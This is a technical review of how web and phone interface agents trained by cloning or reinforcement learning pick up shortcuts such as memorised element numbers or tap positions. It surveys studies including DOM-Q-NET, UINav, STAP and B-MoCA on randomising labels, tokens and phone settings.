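Here Q_shallow comes from the overlaps, Q_deep comes from the rest of the network, and σ(u) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. On a flight-booking form with more than 700 airports, QWeb never succeeded without the overlaps, even when the reward gave credit for each correct field. With both the overlaps and that reward, it solved the task completely without human demonstrations.

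In the Save example, this strengthens the label relative to the number, but only for the label's exact word, not its meaning.

Jia and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two word vectors point in the same direction, so that near-synonyms could also count as matches. But DOM-Q-NET learns its word vectors from scratch, so two words get similar vectors only if training on the tasks produces them.

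Leaving out the identifier made some elements harder to distinguish. On the click-checkboxes task, many elements had the same attributes, so a version of DOM-Q-NET that used only each element's own attributes gave them identical descriptions and failed. The full network passes information between neighbouring elements in the page's tree, usually in three rounds, and it solved the task. A unique identifier would also have distinguished the boxes, but it would have let the network memorise them.

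DOM-Q-NET and DOMNet still take each element's class as input, and a class like `secondary-action` can identify the Submit button almost as reliably as an id. DOM-Q-NET can represent up to 80 class names. On another site, a Submit button may have a class the network has learned nothing about, or one it associates with a different kind of element.

An agent can also use an element's position in the list as a cue. QWeb passes the elements in order through an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, so the same button can get a different score in a different position. DOM-Q-NET scores every element with the same function and combines neighbours by addition, so reordering the list without changing the tree leaves each element's score unchanged. This equivariance to renumbering is built into DOM-Q-NET, whereas a language model must learn it from examples.

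### Overfitting to ten demonstrations

Liu and colleagues trained DOMNet in two ways, each with ten demonstrations per task. The baseline copied the demonstrations by behaviour cloning and then continued with reinforcement learning. The alternative, workflow-guided exploration, used the demonstrations only to narrow down what the agent tried:

1. For every demonstrated action, a program lists general descriptions that fit it. In an email task, "click an element near the text 'Bob'" and "click any image" might both fit the same click. A workflow is a sequence of such descriptions, one per step.
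2. A simple exploration policy picks a description at each step and chooses at random among the actions that fit. It ignores the current page when it picks the description. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of descriptions that lead to reward.
3. Successful episodes go into a store from which DOMNet learns. DOMNet also practises on its own and adds its successes to the store.

Under this scheme, DOMNet never trains on the demonstrations themselves. The program writes the descriptions in a language that can refer to an element's tag, text, class or position relative to other elements, but has no term for an id or a number.

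Over eleven tasks, most of them from MiniWoB++, workflow-guided exploration succeeded more often than the baseline by an average of 42 percentage points. The gain varied widely from task to task:

| Task | What makes it hard | Cloning, then reinforcement | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| click-checkboxes-large | 5 to 12 boxes to tick | 0% | 84% |
| click-checkboxes-soft | instruction uses synonyms | 51% | 94% |
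| click-checkboxes-transfer | training has at most 3 boxes to tick | 64% | 64% |
| multi-orderings | fields change order | 5% | 100% |
| multi-layouts | layout changes | 99% | 100% |
| email-inbox-nl | wording of the instruction varies | 28% | 93% |

The baseline agents tended to press Submit too early, for example before they had ticked all the boxes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is probably because Submit appears in every demonstration, while the boxes vary. The agents also sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to overfitting to parts of the demonstrations.

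Early submission looks much like the habit of pressing number 7, but an agent can also learn it without copying demonstrations. QWeb had no demonstrations on the flight form, and without its aids it too ended up pressing Submit at the first step. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and successes were too rare to learn from, so QWeb lost the least by failing quickly. When Gur and colleagues removed the step penalty, QWeb either still submitted at once or acted at random until time ran out.

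Workflow-guided exploration also makes successes more common, so its 42 points probably come from both less overfitting and more frequent reward. More demonstrations helped the baseline, which supports the overfitting explanation. But on each of the hard tasks that Liu and colleagues compared, the baseline with 1,000 demonstrations still performed well below workflow-guided exploration with ten.

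This is mostly ordinary overfitting, because the agents did badly on new pages from the same source. An agent with a shortcut that works on all such pages, such as recognising Submit by its class, would have done well on them. Click-checkboxes-transfer is the only task whose demands differ between training and test, and workflow-guided exploration brought no gain there.

### A network that designs the training pages

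In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can collect demonstrations for every website. They trained a generator agent to design practice websites for navigation agents, which learned by an actor-critic method without demonstrations.

The generator works with 40 ready-made page parts, such as a "First Name" text box, a menu bar or a row of products. Of these, 26 add a field to the instruction when they appear. The other 14 are mostly distractors or lead to another page. One round of training goes as follows:

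1. The generator chooses how many pages the site has. It then repeatedly picks a part and a page to put it on, or skips its turn, which keeps the site smaller.
2. Software builds the site and the instruction that goes with it.
3. Two navigating agents, A and P, each attempt the task and earn rewards R_A and R_P.
4. The generator earns the regret, max(R_A, R_P) − (R_A + R_P)/2.
5. Policy gradient updates move the generator towards higher regret and each navigator towards higher reward of its own.

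The regret equals half the gap between the two rewards. If success brings 1 and failure −1, the regret is 1 when one navigator succeeds and the other fails, and 0 when both get the same result. The actual rewards also include partial credit and a small penalty for each step. A site where both navigators fail therefore gives the generator as little reward as one where both succeed. A generator rewarded simply for making a navigator fail would have an incentive to build impossible sites.

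An earlier method, PAIRED, permanently treated one of the two navigators as the stronger agent, and it failed to learn these tasks. Gur and colleagues instead treat whichever navigator did better in the current round as the stronger one. They also add a budget rule that pushes the generator to add more parts when the better navigator's reward is positive and to skip more often when it is negative.

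The test used login, address, payment, flight-booking and shopping sites that the agents had not seen in training, each at four levels of difficulty. Agents trained with the budget rule succeeded in more than 80% of tasks at the easiest level and continued to perform well as the sites grew harder. In every task, they outperformed agents trained on randomly assembled sites. They also outperformed agents trained on a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty; those agents got worse later in training as the sites became too hard for them.

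Randomly assembled sites also put the same text box in different places and next to different elements, which makes position a less reliable cue. The advantage over random sites must therefore come largely from better-judged difficulty, and it provides little evidence about shortcuts. The test sites are also built from the same 40 parts, so an agent that learned to recognise a "First Name" box by its exact wording will find the same wording in the test. The experiment shows that agents can handle new combinations of familiar elements, which a test on redrawn versions of a single page cannot show.

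### How far small pages stand in for real sites

Liu and colleagues also tried a real page, the flight search form of Alaska Airlines' mobile site. It had over 200 elements, compared with about 10 to 50 in a MiniWoB task, and took at least 11 actions to complete. DOMNet earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 after a single demonstration, while Shi and colleagues' system had reached 0.57 with around 80. On a harder version with more fields, DOMNet earned 0.86 after ten demonstrations. To run the experiment, Liu and colleagues copied the page, replaced its server with a script and froze the date at 1 March 2017. The agent trained and was tested on that one form, so the result is good evidence that it can learn long tasks on crowded pages, but doesn't show whether it could use a redesigned form or another airline's.

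MiniWoB tasks are also narrow. Jia and colleagues observe that most of them have only one correct course of action, such as entering a word in the search box and clicking the matching link. DOM-Q-NET solved most of its tasks with no representation of the instruction beyond the word matches. A network trained on a single task can store the procedure in its parameters and use the instruction only to fill in the names. When Jia and colleagues trained one network on nine tasks together, attention to the instruction made a much bigger difference to the speed of learning. The joint network needed about 63,000 steps of experience, compared with a total of 127,000 for nine separate networks. This shows that practice on one task helps with another when the network trains on both, but the comparison doesn't measure success on tasks left out of training.

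Researchers now use the tasks in stricter ways. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) divides MiniWoB++ into 99 tasks for training and 23 for testing, which tests agents on new types of task. But some tasks in the collection are similar, including four versions of a task about choosing a date, so a held-out task can resemble one that the agent has practised.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) fine-tunes a 9-billion-parameter model on data from WebArena's sites and keeps MiniWoB out of training. The model's success rate on MiniWoB rose by 5.8 percentage points, with the largest gain, 11.4 points, on typing tasks. Some skill at handling elements evidently carries over from larger sites to small pages. On 185 long tasks in the business software ServiceNow, the same fine-tuning raised success from 2.2% to only 9.7%, and the model solved none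 of the 57 tasks that involved dashboards.

*Back to Basics* (2026) examines whether a small web agent should practise whole tasks or single interactions, such as dragging an item. It criticises MiniWoB++ for testing interactions only in isolation, and reports that gains from practising them do not automatically transfer to full tasks. Its agent therefore pairs the trained model with a planner that breaks a task into interactions the model has practised. High scores on MiniWoB are thus weak evidence that an agent can complete a task on a real site, even if it clicks and types correctly.

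The early networks did without the elements' `ref` numbers as a cue, but a language model that writes its own actions on the old tasks needs them. In the current library, an agent that clicks by element must give the element's `ref` in its action.

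## Training with randomised labels, positions and identities

No published study appears to have compared an interface agent trained by reinforcement learning with fixed element numbers to one trained the same way with shuffled numbers. It is therefore unknown how much of a real agent's success depends on memorised numbers. The closest experiments either shuffle the elements without training the agent, or randomise names, labels and positions while training it on recorded examples, without a reward.

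### The missing comparison

*WebAgent-R1* (2025) trains a suitable web agent on 647 tasks with a variant of GRPO. The agent names its target by number. In one printed example, it clicks element 7, the "Reports" section of a sidebar, and then element 27, the "Bestsellers" report. Before each click, it writes a short note describing the element. This note doesn't prove that the agent chose the element by its label, because training could reinforce a memorised note and a memorised number together.

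An experimenter could test for the shortcut directly by training two copies of such a model on the same tasks, one with the usual numbers and one with new numbers in every episode, and then testing both copies under both kinds of numbering. If the first copy did well with the usual numbers and badly with new ones, it would have learned the shortcut. Shuffling removes an easy cue, and it slowed learning in the Save example, so the experimenter would also have to compare the copies at several points in training.

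Fixed numbering is still in use. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2026) gives every interactive element on a web page a sequential number, so that the model can answer "element=42" instead of writing a long path through the page's code. The numbers seem to vary more on WebArena's sites. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) prints successive versions of an agent's prompt for the GitLab site, and one revision added a warning that element numbers change on every step and that the agent must never reuse a number from its earlier reasoning. Like Vardanyan's version numbers, this warning addresses outdated numbers, not numbers the agent has memorised.

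The closest thing to a direct test is *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024), a study of how the order of page elements affects agents. Chi and colleagues tested GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without further training, on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. The models received a screenshot with numbered boxes and a text list of the page's elements in the order of the page's code. Chi and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time, and they removed the order by listing the elements in a random sequence.

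When the list of page elements was shuffled, GPT-4V's success rate fell from 74.07% to 44.44%, and Gemini's from 64.03% to 37.04%. Gemini did about as badly (35.18%) when the list kept its order but lost the text of its elements. Removing the HTML tags, which give each element's type, lowered its success rate by only about 3 points. Repeated runs of GPT-4V on the unchanged list varied by about 5.6 points, so chance can't explain its 30-point drop. The choice of tasks may have enlarged the drop, though, because Chi and colleagues used only easy tasks that an earlier agent had already solved with the ordinary order.

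The models were not trained on these tasks, so they had no chance to learn that Save is the seventh line, and a memorised position is an unlikely cause. A better explanation is that the order carries information about which elements belong together. In page order, a price usually comes next to its product and a text field next to its caption, and a random order separates them. Chi and colleagues also ordered the elements with t-SNE, a method that can keep neighbours on the screen close together in the list. The models consistently did better with this order than with a random one.

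Shuffling the lines during training could therefore remove information the agent needs. Shuffling only the numbers avoids this because each element keeps its neighbours, but the agent can still use a line's position as a shortcut. An experimenter could vary the position with less disruption by adding or removing whole blocks, such as the cookie notice on the login page.

### Random names for functions

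Researchers have trained language models in a similar way for function calling, in which the model receives a request and a list of functions and writes a call to the right one. Each function has a name, a description and some parameters. The name works much like an HTML id, and the description works much like a label.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, argue that models rely too much on the names. If a function called `fetch_data` reads a user database in the training examples, the model may pick any function called `fetch_data` in the test, even one that does something else. To prevent this, they fine-tuned models on examples with altered names:

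1. Software replaces the name of each function on the list with a random string.
2. It does the same to the names of the parameters.
3. It randomises the parameters' default values and adds them to the descriptions.
4. It rewrites the correct answer to use the new names.

The last step matches the rule for recorded demonstrations in the Save task, where the answer must change when the screen does. This is supervised fine-tuning, with no reward.

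In one test, Lin and colleagues replaced the names with random strings and left the descriptions intact. An existing model, xLAM-1B-fc, did much worse than before, while Hammer's performance fell far less. This is good evidence that xLAM-1B-fc depended on names, but weaker evidence for the training method, because the models also differ in other ways. For instance, Hammer's training data included 7,500 additional examples to teach it to recognise when no function on the list fits the request.

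*ToolPRM* (2025) isolates the effect of random names by training a model that guides another model in writing function calls, once with random names in part of the training data and once without. The average score on a standard set of function-calling tests was 85.61 with random names and 84.90 without. The gain is small, but the tests keep the functions' original names, so a model that relies on names loses little. The comparison would be better evidence about shortcuts if the tests had used random names too.

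Replacing a name like `fetch_data` with a random string also removes information about the function. Randomising an element number, such as the 4 beside "Log in", does not have this drawback because the number doesn't describe the element.

### UINav: altering the elements that don't matter

*UINav* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built at Google that operates Android phones and learns by behaviour cloning. A second network, the referee, checks whether the agent has completed a task, and people use its output to find where the agent needs more demonstrations. The agent's own network has only 320,000 parameters and receives text as vectors from a small pretrained language model.

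The network receives five attributes of each element:

- its type, such as button or icon
- its text, which includes the visible text, the description for screen readers and the resource identifier that a developer gave it
- its bounding box, four numbers that give its place and size
- how well its text matches the instruction
- its state, such as whether a checkbox is ticked

A Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, then relates each element to all the others on the screen. The agent scores the elements against the instruction and acts on the highest-scoring one. Like the early MiniWoB networks, the agent has no element number to copy, but it can still learn a shortcut from the resource identifier or the bounding box.

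Li and colleagues alter demonstrations during training to get more out of each one. Their software picks some "non-critical" elements at random and, with a set probability, either replaces the vector for the element's text with a random vector or adds random offsets to the four numbers of its bounding box, which moves and resizes the element. The recorded action stays the same. The software makes new changes as training proceeds and leaves only 1% of samples unaltered. Li and colleagues intend this to teach the agent which elements it can ignore.

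On the login screen, the software might scramble the heading and move the "Forgot password?" link but leave the "Log in" button's text, resource identifier and position unchanged. If the button is in the same position in every demonstration, an agent that has memorised that position will still get every altered example right. Shuffling numbers, by contrast, also changes the cue on the correct element.

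UINav's augmentation instead addresses shortcuts that involve the rest of the screen. For example, an agent might recognise the login page by a promotional banner rather than by the login fields. If training often randomises the banner's text, the banner becomes an unreliable cue.

The random vectors might also introduce a new shortcut. If they don't resemble the vector of any real text, the agent can learn that an element with such a vector is never the right one. This shortcut would do no harm in real use, where such vectors don't occur, but it would make the altered examples easier than they look.

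### How much the augmentation helped

Li and colleagues tested UINav on MoTIF, a dataset of recorded tasks in Android applications. A step counts as correct if the agent's action matches the recorded one, and a task counts as correct if every step matches. One part of the test has new tasks in familiar applications, and the other has familiar tasks in unseen applications.

| Agent | New tasks: tasks right | New tasks: steps right | Unseen applications: tasks right | Unseen applications: steps right |
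|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Act, the best earlier system | 32.4% | 66.4% | 28.3% | 67.7% |
| UINav without augmentation | 37.9% | 73.7% | 36.8% | 66.8% |
| UINav with augmentation | 39.4% | 74.9% | 39.7% | 68.4% |
| UINav with augmentation and masked instructions | 68.3% | 89.7% | 59.6% | 81.9% |

The augmentation produced a modest gain, although Li and colleagues call it highly effective. It raised the share of tasks the agent got right by 1.5 percentage points in familiar applications and 2.9 points in unseen ones. The larger gain in unseen applications would be expected if the augmentation had weakened cues specific to the training applications. But the table gives no spread over repeated runs, and the 1.4-point difference between the gains could easily be chance.

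Masking the instructions helped far more, adding 28.9 points on new tasks and 19.9 on unseen applications. In "Search for tiktok in Google", the software replaces "tiktok" with a placeholder, so the agent sees the same instruction whatever the user wants to find. The software also gives the agent a measure of how closely each element's text matches the original word. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn from examples that the search term can vary. The augmentation, by contrast, leaves the altered elements on the screen but makes them unreliable as cues.

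All these agents learned from demonstrations. The test compares their actions with recordings, so a different but equally good route through an application counts as wrong.

### Choosing the wrong elements

Li and colleagues don't explain how their software decides which elements are non-critical. Two of their examples show why it would be risky to use the simplest rule, which would be to treat every element as non-critical except the one the demonstrator clicked.

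In the first example, the agent is told to send a WhatsApp message to Jerry. It should type the message if the open conversation is with Jerry, and press the back button if it is with Tom. The correct action therefore depends on the name in the title bar, even though the demonstrator never clicks it. Under the simple rule, the software could replace the title's text vector with a random one and keep "type the message" as the correct action. The agent would then lose its main evidence about who will receive the message.

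The damage would depend on how often this happened. The agent can still learn the right rule from screens where the title is intact, so an occasional mistake would mostly waste examples. UINav also records the match between an element's text and the instruction as a separate attribute, which neither alteration changes, so the agent might still detect that the title matches "Jerry". If the software hid both the title and the match on nearly every screen, training would do little to teach the agent to check the recipient.

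The second example is a settings screen with several switches that look the same apart from their position and whether they are on. Each switch's caption is a separate element. When asked to turn a setting off, the agent should click the caption if the switch is on and do nothing if it is already off. Li and colleagues think the agent probably matches captions to switches by their horizontal alignment. An offset could line up a caption with the wrong switch, and the example would then teach the agent to act on the state of another setting. The agent might be able to tell that a random text vector is faulty, but a shifted box looks like an ordinary one.

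The software can also make the opposite error and protect an element that doesn't matter, such as the promotional banner. The banner then stays the same in every altered copy, so the agent can keep using it as a cue. This error does less harm because it only loses the benefit of randomising the banner. Li and colleagues tested neither kind of error.

### Real variety across applications

Li and colleagues also trained UINav on 3,661 demonstrations of their own, covering 43 tasks in 128 applications and websites. They varied each task's starting state with random clicks and changes to settings such as font size and screen orientation. On 596 further samples, the agent completed 90.6% of the tasks. The tasks were the same as in training, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the agent would work in unseen applications.

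Li and colleagues collected an average of 33 demonstrations for each task tied to a single application, but over 1,700 for the search task, which had to work in more than 100 applications. These numbers are probably higher than necessary, since they cared more about accuracy than about saving demonstrations. Still, applications differ in ways that random vectors and offsets don't imitate. Some search bars need a click on an icon after typing, some show results as the user types, and others stay hidden until the user opens them. Moving the surrounding elements in a demonstration from one application doesn't show the agent how search works in another.

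### STAP: new tokens in every epoch

UINav does not randomise the identity of the correct element. *STAP* (Fan and Liu, 2026) randomises the identity of every item, including the correct one, but it addresses the simpler problem of predicting which application a phone user will open next. It learns from recorded phone use by supervised training, and it neither operates the phone nor receives a reward.

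The input is a list of events, each recording an application, whether the user opened or closed it, and the time. Earlier models of this kind have a fixed vocabulary of applications and can't handle any outside it. STAP has 200 arbitrary tokens instead. For each user, the software assigns a different token to every application, and it draws a new assignment for every pass through the training data. The model predicts a token, and the software translates it back into an application.

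Suppose a user switches back and forth between Maps and Music. In one epoch the model might see the tokens 17, 142, 17, 142, and in the next 88, 5, 88, 5. It can learn that some users alternate between two applications, but not that 142 follows 17.

Fan and Liu trained STAP on phone use recorded in Shanghai in 2016 and tested it on records from North America in 2017 and 2018, with different users and applications. To test whether redrawing mattered, they also trained a version in which each user kept one random assignment for all epochs. The table compares both versions with two simple rules that need no training.

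| Prediction method | First guess right | Right answer in top three | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAP, tokens redrawn every epoch | 68.95% | 85.19% | 90.55% |
| STAP, tokens fixed for each user | 62.12% | 77.59% | 80.90% |
| The user's most frequent applications | 29.14% | 64.42% | 80.45% |
| The user's most recent applications | 0.00% | 79.95% | 87.96% |

Fan and Liu report that fixing the tokens cost 6.5 points on the first guess and 9.7 points in the top five, although the scores they print for the first guess differ by 6.8. Over five runs, the first-guess score of the redrawn version varied by less than 0.1 points, so the effect is real. The fixed version even did worse in the top five than a plain list of the last five applications used. (The first guess of that list is always wrong because Fan and Liu merged repeated uses of an application, so the next one is never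 the same as the last.)

STAP's best score, for including the right candidate in its top five, was less than 3 points higher than the simple list's. Its advantage was in ranking the candidates, as it put the right one first more than twice as often as the frequency-based rule.

### Random once is not enough

Both versions of STAP use random tokens, but the fixed version keeps the same tokens in every epoch, so the model can memorise them. The model trained on fixed tokens stopped improving after about 25 epochs and then overfitted, while the one trained on redrawn tokens kept improving for more than 1,000.

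The same would apply to element numbers. If a programmer assigns random numbers only once, when preparing a set of demonstrations, the agent can memorise them. If the "Log in" button is always number 83 instead of 4, for example, the shortcut works as well as before. The software has to draw new numbers each time it shows the agent a demonstration.

The model's memorisation in the fixed version of STAP is ordinary overfitting, which differs somewhat from the shortcut in the Save task. Save was always number 7, but token 17 in the fixed version can be Maps for one user and Music for another. Knowing the token therefore doesn't help with a new user, and the model can only memorise what particular users did. The overfitting showed up on new users from the same dataset. A version closer to the Save task would give each application one token for all users and epochs. Fan and Liu didn't run that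 version, because it would tie the model to the applications in the training data and rule out the test on a different set.

### Working out what a token stands for

An arbitrary token is useful only if something else shows what it refers to. For an element number, the label beside it does this. STAP has no labels, so it has to infer an application's role from how the user has used it. Fan and Liu gave the model up to 4,096 events at a time. Accuracy rose steadily as they lengthened the history up to that limit, but barely improved beyond it.

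They also prove that a long enough history can make up for the missing identities. Let φ be an assignment of tokens to applications. An ideal predictor that doesn't know φ averages over all the possibilities:

P(next | history) = Σ_φ P_φ(next | history) · P(φ | history)

Here P_φ is the prediction that would be right if φ were the true assignment, and P(φ | history) is the weight given to φ based on how well it predicted the events so far. After each event, assignments that gave it a high probability gain weight relative to the others. In the long run, a wrong assignment loses its weight unless its predictions become the same as those of the true one, so the weighted average approaches the prediction of someone who knows the true assignment. The proof assumes that the weights converge and that the true assignment keeps some weight.

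An interface agent rarely has that much evidence. It may see a button two or three times in an episode, and if the software renumbers the elements on every screen, the button has a different number each time. Without a label or an icon, the agent would have little to identify the button by. STAP therefore supports shuffling numbers where the screen still describes its elements, but gives no reason to hide the descriptions too.

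Discarding identities seems to reduce accuracy moderately even in STAP's own task. When Fan and Liu trained and tested on different users from the same dataset, STAP's first guess was right 71.3% of the time on the North American data and 50.0% on the Shanghai data. MAPLE, an app predictor with a fixed vocabulary (unrelated to the phone agent of that name), scored 76.4% and 52.3%. The comparison is rough because Fan and Liu took MAPLE's scores from an earlier publication rather than rerunning MAPLE on their own version of the data.

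### Prediction without action

STAP's wrong predictions don't affect what the user does next, so its mistakes don't compound as an interface agent's wrong clicks can. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether an agent trained on shuffled numbers would complete longer tasks. It also can't show whether such an agent would rely on the meaning of the labels or on another shortcut, such as exact wording or position, because STAP's input includes none of these cues.

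For about the first ten epochs of training, STAP's first guess was right about 0.5% of the time, no better than choosing at random among 200 tokens. Its accuracy then jumped to roughly 40% within about five epochs. Fan and Liu have no explanation for the jump, but they found that it came later when the model received longer histories.

Supervised training can get through such a phase, but GRPO would nearly stall, as it can in the Save example, because at a success rate of 0.5%, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. An agent built on a pretrained language model would start with a much higher success rate, so shuffled numbers should slow its learning much less.

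## B-MoCA: training on phones with different settings

In *B-MoCA*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) trained agents to operate Android phones, using phones with different settings. They trained most of these agents by behaviour cloning and a few by reinforcement learning. The models are long out of date, but the experiment compares agents trained on a few configurations with agents trained on many.

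Roboticists call this kind of training "domain randomisation". As *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) explains, they vary the textures, lighting and colours in a simulator so that a robot's policy can't memorise one environment. An agent trained on fixed screenshots is like a robot that has seen only one version of the simulator.

### Forty-five configurations

B-MoCA has 131 everyday tasks, such as "create alarm at 10:30 am", in applications including Clock, Chrome, Walmart and Wikipedia. The agent works on an emulated phone. A program decides whether the task succeeded by checking the system log, the application's stored data or the state of certain elements.

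B-MoCA has 45 phone configurations, 35 for training and 10 for testing. They differ in icon position and size, wallpaper, language and device type, and some use a dark theme. The applications are the same in training and testing, so an agent can be tested on a task it has practised, in an application it has trained on, with only the phone's settings changed. This doesn't quite match any of the three levels that Gu and colleagues distinguish. It makes a drop in success easier to interpret than a drop in a new application.

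The randomisation has two gaps. First, all 35 training configurations use a Pixel 3, while the test adds three other Pixel models and a tablet. Training therefore doesn't penalise an agent for relying on the proportions of a Pixel 3 screen. Second, each configuration is a stored snapshot, so its icons are in the same places every time the agent returns to it. An agent could learn to recognise a wallpaper and recall where the icons are on that phone, much as STAP could memorise tokens that stayed the same in every epoch.

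### A number or a place on the screen

Lee and colleagues' text agents read a list of elements that software compiles from Android's internal tree. Each entry has a numeric tag, a type, a description and, where the developer supplied one, a resource identifier. The agent taps an element by naming its tag. In one demonstration, a person swipes up on a home screen with tags 0 to 38, opening a screen with tags 0 to 83, and then chooses `tap(74)`.

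The software numbers every node of the tree, including invisible containers, so one extra icon or container raises all later tags. Some settings therefore change tags as a side effect. For example, Android lists applications alphabetically in the phone's language, so changing the language moves an application in the list and probably changes its tag. Inside an application, however, the tree may be nearly identical on every Pixel 3, so a button could keep its tag in most of the training configurations. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the right tag changed, so it is unclear how reliable the tags were as a cue.

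The image agents don't see tags. They choose among 385 actions: taps on 378 fixed points in a 14-by-27 grid, four swipes, and the back, home and overview buttons. The grid is the same on every screen, so the shortcut available to them is to memorize where to tap.

These agents also receive the screenshot at only 128 by 256 pixels, which probably makes the text under an icon illegible. If so, they have to rely on the icon's appearance or position, even if training favours using the label.

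### Seven configurations or thirty-five

Lee and colleagues trained the image agents by behaviour cloning on six of the harder tasks. They recorded the 210 demonstrations themselves, one for each task in each training configuration. In one of the six tasks, Language, the agent must reach the "add a language" page in the phone's settings within seven steps.

On this task, agents trained on 7 configurations succeeded in 23% of attempts on the test phones, and agents trained on all 35 succeeded in 53%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that randomising the settings works. The result is encouraging, but the second group also had five times as many demonstrations, 210 instead of 42. More demonstrations can help even when the environment is no more varied, as they did for the cloned agents on MiniWoB++. A fairer comparison would have given the first group 35 demonstrations of each task,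 recorded on the same 7 configurations.

Even the agents trained on 35 configurations succeeded on the Language task more than 90% of the time on the training phones but less than 60% of the time on the test phones. Lee and colleagues report that the agents struggled most when an unseen device severely changed the screen's appearance. The agents may have memorised the positions of elements, which differ between devices, or they may have looked for the right icon and failed to recognise it at another size. Moving the icons on an otherwise unchanged phone would help to distinguish these explanations, but Lee and colleagues ran that test only on GPT-4o, which they had not trained.

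The agent had many chances to memorise the demonstrations during training. Training used 128,000 samples (4,000 batches of 32) from demonstrations that contain at most about 2,300 steps, if they kept to the tasks' step limits. The agent therefore saw each recorded screen more than 50 times on average, with the icons in the same places and the same correct tap. Element numbers are much easier to change on each pass than icon positions, because a new icon layout needs a new screenshot and a new place to tap.

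### Moved icons and missing icons

Lee and colleagues also tested large language models on all 131 tasks without any training on B-MoCA. The models worked from the text list alone, on three of the test phones. The first phone had every application needed for the tasks on its home screen. The second had a random selection and arrangement of icons and a different icon size. The third also had a different wallpaper and was set to Korean.

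| Model | First phone | Second phone | Third phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 48.9% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3 (70 billion parameters) | 36.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

The researchers changed one setting at a time to find out which affected GPT-4o most. Moving the icons hurt its performance the most. Enlarging the display hurt performance more than shrinking it. The model performed fairly well with the language set to Korean and even better with French.

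Lee and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's drop in performance when icons were moved to the need to explore. Rearranging the icons also took some of them off the home screen, so the agent had to open the full list of applications to find them. When Wikipedia was missing from the home screen, GPT-4o tapped Walmart instead. Memorised positions are an unlikely explanation for the drop, because GPT-4o had never practised on these phones and chose icons by tag from a list that included their names.

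An agent that has memorised an icon's position taps the old place even when the icon is visible somewhere else. In the Wikipedia case, the icon wasn't visible, and the agent should have swiped up to look for it. Training with shuffled positions would do little to fix this second failure unless some of the training phones also hid the icon, so that the agent had to practise searching.

One behavior of GPT-4o did resemble the number shortcut. When the prompt included three human demonstrations, the model often chose the last action of a demonstration, regardless of its progress in its own task. If that action was a tap, the model would be copying a tag from a different phone, where the number might belong to another element. The demonstrations still raised average success on the six harder tasks from 41% to 49%, though success on the Wikipedia task fell from 30% to 20%. Because the model was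 copying from its prompt, this result doesn't show what training would do.

### Did Llama-3 memorise the tags?

The agents most exposed to the number shortcut were copies of a smaller Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 210 demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The agents read the text list and replied with an action, without first describing the screen or giving a reason. They completed both alarm tasks on test phones that closely resembled the training phones. They failed the Language and Wikipedia tasks on most test phones and did not generalise to Korean or to the tablet.

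In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compare how accurately these agents predicted the recorded actions with how well they operated a phone. The agents predicted the training actions with high accuracy but had limited success on both the training phones and the test phones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a failure to recover from errors and don't mention the tags.

The failures on the training phones suggest that the tags are not the main cause. A memorised tag should still work there, because the snapshot restores the same home screen and applications. Accumulated error, the usual weakness of behaviour cloning, is a better explanation. For instance, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

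The causes of the failures in Korean and on the tablet are harder to identify. Korean reorders the list of applications and a tablet can arrange its screens differently, so either could shift the tags. But Korean also replaces the labels, and the small Llama-3 may be poor at reading Korean. GPT-4o used the same tags and performed better, but this proves little, because it is a much stronger model and had no training from which to memorise them. The resource identifiers stay the same in every language, so an agent that relied on them would have been partly protected from the change of language wherever they were informative.

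Lee and colleagues' results therefore do not show whether Llama-3 memorised tags. A direct test would change only the tags on a training phone. If success then collapsed, the change in tags would be the cause.

### Reinforcement learning on ten phones and on one

Lee and colleagues ran small reinforcement learning experiments, all with image agents that choose among the 385 actions. They tried PPO and a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a form of deep Q-learning that keeps two sets of value estimates to avoid overestimating how good actions are. The agents had pretrained image and instruction encoders but started without any of the cloned agents' skill.

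In the first experiment, the agents trained on 10 configurations, with a reward only for completing the task, and were then tested on the 10 test configurations. PPO updated after every five episodes. DDQN drew a quarter of its training samples from successful attempts and the rest from failures. On "open Gmail", which allows at most four steps, both methods learned the task over three runs, and success on the test phones rose along with success in training. Lee and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the final success rates. They didn't compare the results with training on fewer phones, so the experiment can't show how much the variety contributed.

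On the Language task, the same methods failed even on the training phones. The agents opened the settings application while exploring but didn't reach the right page from there, so they earned no reward to learn from. Such a sequence is hard to find by chance. If four of the 385 actions are right at each step, an agent that picks at random gets a single step right about once in 96 tries, and five in a row about once in 8 billion. This failure comes before any shortcut can form, because an agent that never earns a reward has no successful sequence to memorise. The cloned agents avoided the problem because the demonstrations showed them every step.

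For the second experiment, Lee and colleagues made the reward more frequent. The task was to call 911, which took six steps. The agent earned 1/6 for the first correct step, 2/6 for the second and so on up to 1 for the last, and lost 1 for any other action. They trained DDQN on a single phone for 3,500 episodes. It reached the maximum total of 3.5 by making all six steps without a mistake, but it failed on a slightly different phone.

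Of all the results in B-MoCA, this one looks most like a shortcut learned from reward. An agent trained on only one phone can earn the full reward by tapping six memorised places, much like the policy trained on a single level in Song and colleagues' example. But Lee and colleagues don't report where the agent tapped on the second phone. If it tapped the old grid points while the right buttons were visible elsewhere, that would indicate that it had memorised places. Scattered taps would suggest that the agent no longer recognised what it saw.

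### Later tests with changed displays

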